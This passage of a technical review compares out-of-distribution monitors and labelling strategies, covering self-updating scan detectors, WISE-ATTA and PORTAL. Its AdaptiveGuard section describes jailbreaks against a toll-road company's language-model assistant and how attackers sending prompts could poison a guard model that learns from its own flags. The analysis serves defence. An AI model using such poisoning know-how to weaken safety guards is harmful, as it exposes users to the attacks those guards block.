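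| Dataset | Classes known at start | Classes known at end | Precision, distance | Precision, softmax confidence | Accuracy after adapting | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 10 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 97% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 9 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 22 | 37 of 43 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 87% | 88% |
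| Letters and digits | 24 | 42 of 47 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 71% | 86% |

Distance gave more reliable warnings than softmax confidence on every dataset except traffic signs. The distance monitor also required fewer labels over time, while the softmax monitor sometimes required more, probably because the network was less confident about classes it had just learned. Learning a class from so few examples had a drawback, which was greatest on CIFAR-10. The researchers use the adapted network to help the monitor and leave the original classifier in place.

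The precision figures would be much lower in most real systems. About half the inputs came from new classes at the start, so even random warnings were often correct. Every label also came from the dataset, which simulates a person who is always available and never wrong or unsure. Refitting the monitor was also slow, taking about 41 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 4 for retraining the network.

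### Detectors that learn from their own guesses

Asking a person about every warning is expensive, so some systems update themselves without asking. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented such a method at MICCAI 2025, a conference on medical imaging. Their detector starts with nearest-neighbour distances, measured after Mahalanobis scaling. When a batch of new scans arrives, it labels each scan itself as familiar or unfamiliar, with a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data. It then fits a second detector to the scans it called unfamiliar and combines the two:

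$$s(x) = \sigma_{\text{in}}(x) - \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{out}}(x)$$

A scan now scores highly if it is far from the familiar data and close to the unfamiliar scans seen so far. The weight $\lambda$ is zero until there are some unfamiliar scans, and then depends on how stable the estimates from those scans are. As the collection grows, an ordinary classifier trained to separate the two groups gradually replaces this score.

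This addresses the problem, identified by Li and colleagues, that a detector trained only on familiar data can't determine which directions matter. On chest X-rays, averaged over ten updates, the method let through 35% of diseased scans while accepting 95% of healthy ones. A fixed Mahalanobis detector let through 54%. On retinal photographs the improvement was smaller, from 71% to 62%, and three competing methods did better.

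In these tests, between 10% and 20% of the incoming scans were unfamiliar, and up to 50% were in further tests on chest X-rays. At lower rates, the detector's flags would be much less accurate. When only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, most flags are false alarms, and the detector would learn from them to reject ordinary scans. Having a person check the flagged scans would remove this source of error.

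### AdaptiveGuard and the missing label

Wrong guesses do more harm when they change the classifier as well as the detector. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll-road company whose customers use an assistant built on a language model to ask questions. A guard model first classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models are weak against new kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

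AdaptiveGuard is a small guard model with 137 million parameters. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. If the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, the system updates the guard on that prompt. The update trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged to limit forgetting.

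On ten kinds of jailbreak, the guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for a commonly used guard model about 60 times its size. The smaller guard's F1 score on familiar prompts stayed at about 85% after the updates. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are right. Updating all the weights instead lowered the score to 80%.

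Distance shows that a prompt is unlike the training data, but not whether it is safe or unsafe, so it can't provide the label that an update needs. Yang and colleagues don't describe any step where a person reads the flagged prompts. Their experiments didn't need one, because the correct label was always "unsafe": they had produced every jailbreak themselves from requests already marked as unsafe, and they used only those that the detector had correctly flagged. The results therefore show how quickly the guard learns from correct labels, but not whether the system would get correct labels in use.

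Treating every flagged prompt as unsafe would let the system run without people, but it could also teach the guard to block harmless prompts. The reported detection rates imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of familiar prompts. If it flagged harmless prompts at that rate, and 1% of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, it would flag about 95 jailbreaks and 345 harmless prompts, so nearly four in five updates would be wrong. Unusual harmless prompts would be flagged more often. Feng and colleagues' monitor, for example, flagged almost all Swahili conversations, and a guard that learned from such flags could soon block customers who write in Swahili.

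The guard's own predictions could also serve as labels. A jailbreak that the guard misclassified as safe would then be labeled safe in the training data, and training on it would make the guard more confident in the error.

Fast learning makes both problems worse. If two correct labels are enough to teach the guard a new kind of attack, a few wrong ones may be enough to teach it a new kind of error, and anyone who can send prompts can influence which prompts it learns from. The test on familiar prompts might not reveal these errors, because it contains no unusual harmless prompts. It would be safer to block or escalate a flagged prompt at once but update the guard only after a person has labelled the prompt. The team would also need to test the guard after every update on harmless prompts in other languages and formats.

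### When to spend the label budget

Most research on label budgets studies which inputs to label, while *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies when to label them. Its networks adapt continuously to a stream of images that arrives in batches of 64. They adapt mostly by making their predictions more decisive, and an occasional human label corrects them. The budget covers only some batches, and nobody knows how long the stream will last.

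The method counts the confident predictions in each batch and has one image labeled if the count is high compared with recent batches. This is the opposite of looking for the strangest inputs. The researchers reason that a single correction helps most when the network already handles most of the batch well. Within that batch, they label the image whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly changing average of recent versions of the network, because the network's prediction for that image has not yet settled.

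A pacing rule keeps spending on track. If the target is to label a share $r$ of batches, and the system has used $u$ labels by batch $t$, the share of recent batches that would qualify becomes

$$r + \frac{rt - u}{H}$$

where $H$ sets how quickly the system makes up a shortfall. With a target of 20%, 15 labels used by batch 100 and $H = 50$, the system is 5 labels behind, so it accepts the top 30% of batches until it catches up.

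On one set of shifted images, labelling one image in every fifth batch, or only one image in 320, lowered a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. Labelling an image from three batches in five worked nearly as well as labelling one from every batch. The timing rule contributed only part of this improvement, since on natural shifts the complete method was just 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points better than an older method that spread the same number of labels evenly. The rule tended to use more labels early in the stream, when the network was least adapted to the new images.

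This suggests saving some of the labeling budget to use soon after a shift begins. A change in the distance p-values can reveal the shift. But Huzaifa and colleagues also found that the benefit fell sharply when labels arrived late, so a team whose reviewers take days to answer is probably better off retraining periodically on everything it has collected.

Labels also help decide whether a change to the model is an improvement, and labelling for this purpose can stop early. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, developed PORTAL, which chooses among several versions of a classifier for each batch. Each label tests all the versions at once, but only inputs on which they disagree can show which is better. PORTAL stops requesting labels when the remaining ones could no longer change the choice, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.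 On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, PORTAL used 612 labels and a method with a fixed number per batch used 7,065, and both were about 79% accurate. Always using the best single version would have been slightly more accurate and required no labels, but nobody could have known in advance which version that was.

Their analysis also contains a warning for any team that labels mainly distant inputs. Suppose one model is truly better by $\Delta$, the team's choice of inputs biases the comparison by $b$, and the difference between the models varies from input to input with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $m$ labels, the probability of choosing the worse model is

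$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta + b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. More labels reduce this probability only if $\Delta + b$ is positive.

For example, retraining might raise accuracy by 10 points on the most distant tenth of inputs and lower it by 2 points on the rest, making the new model 0.8 points less accurate overall. A team that compares the models only on distant inputs sees a gain of 10 points, so $\Delta + b = -0.1$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the team chooses the worse model 84% of the time with 25 labels and 98% of the time with 100.
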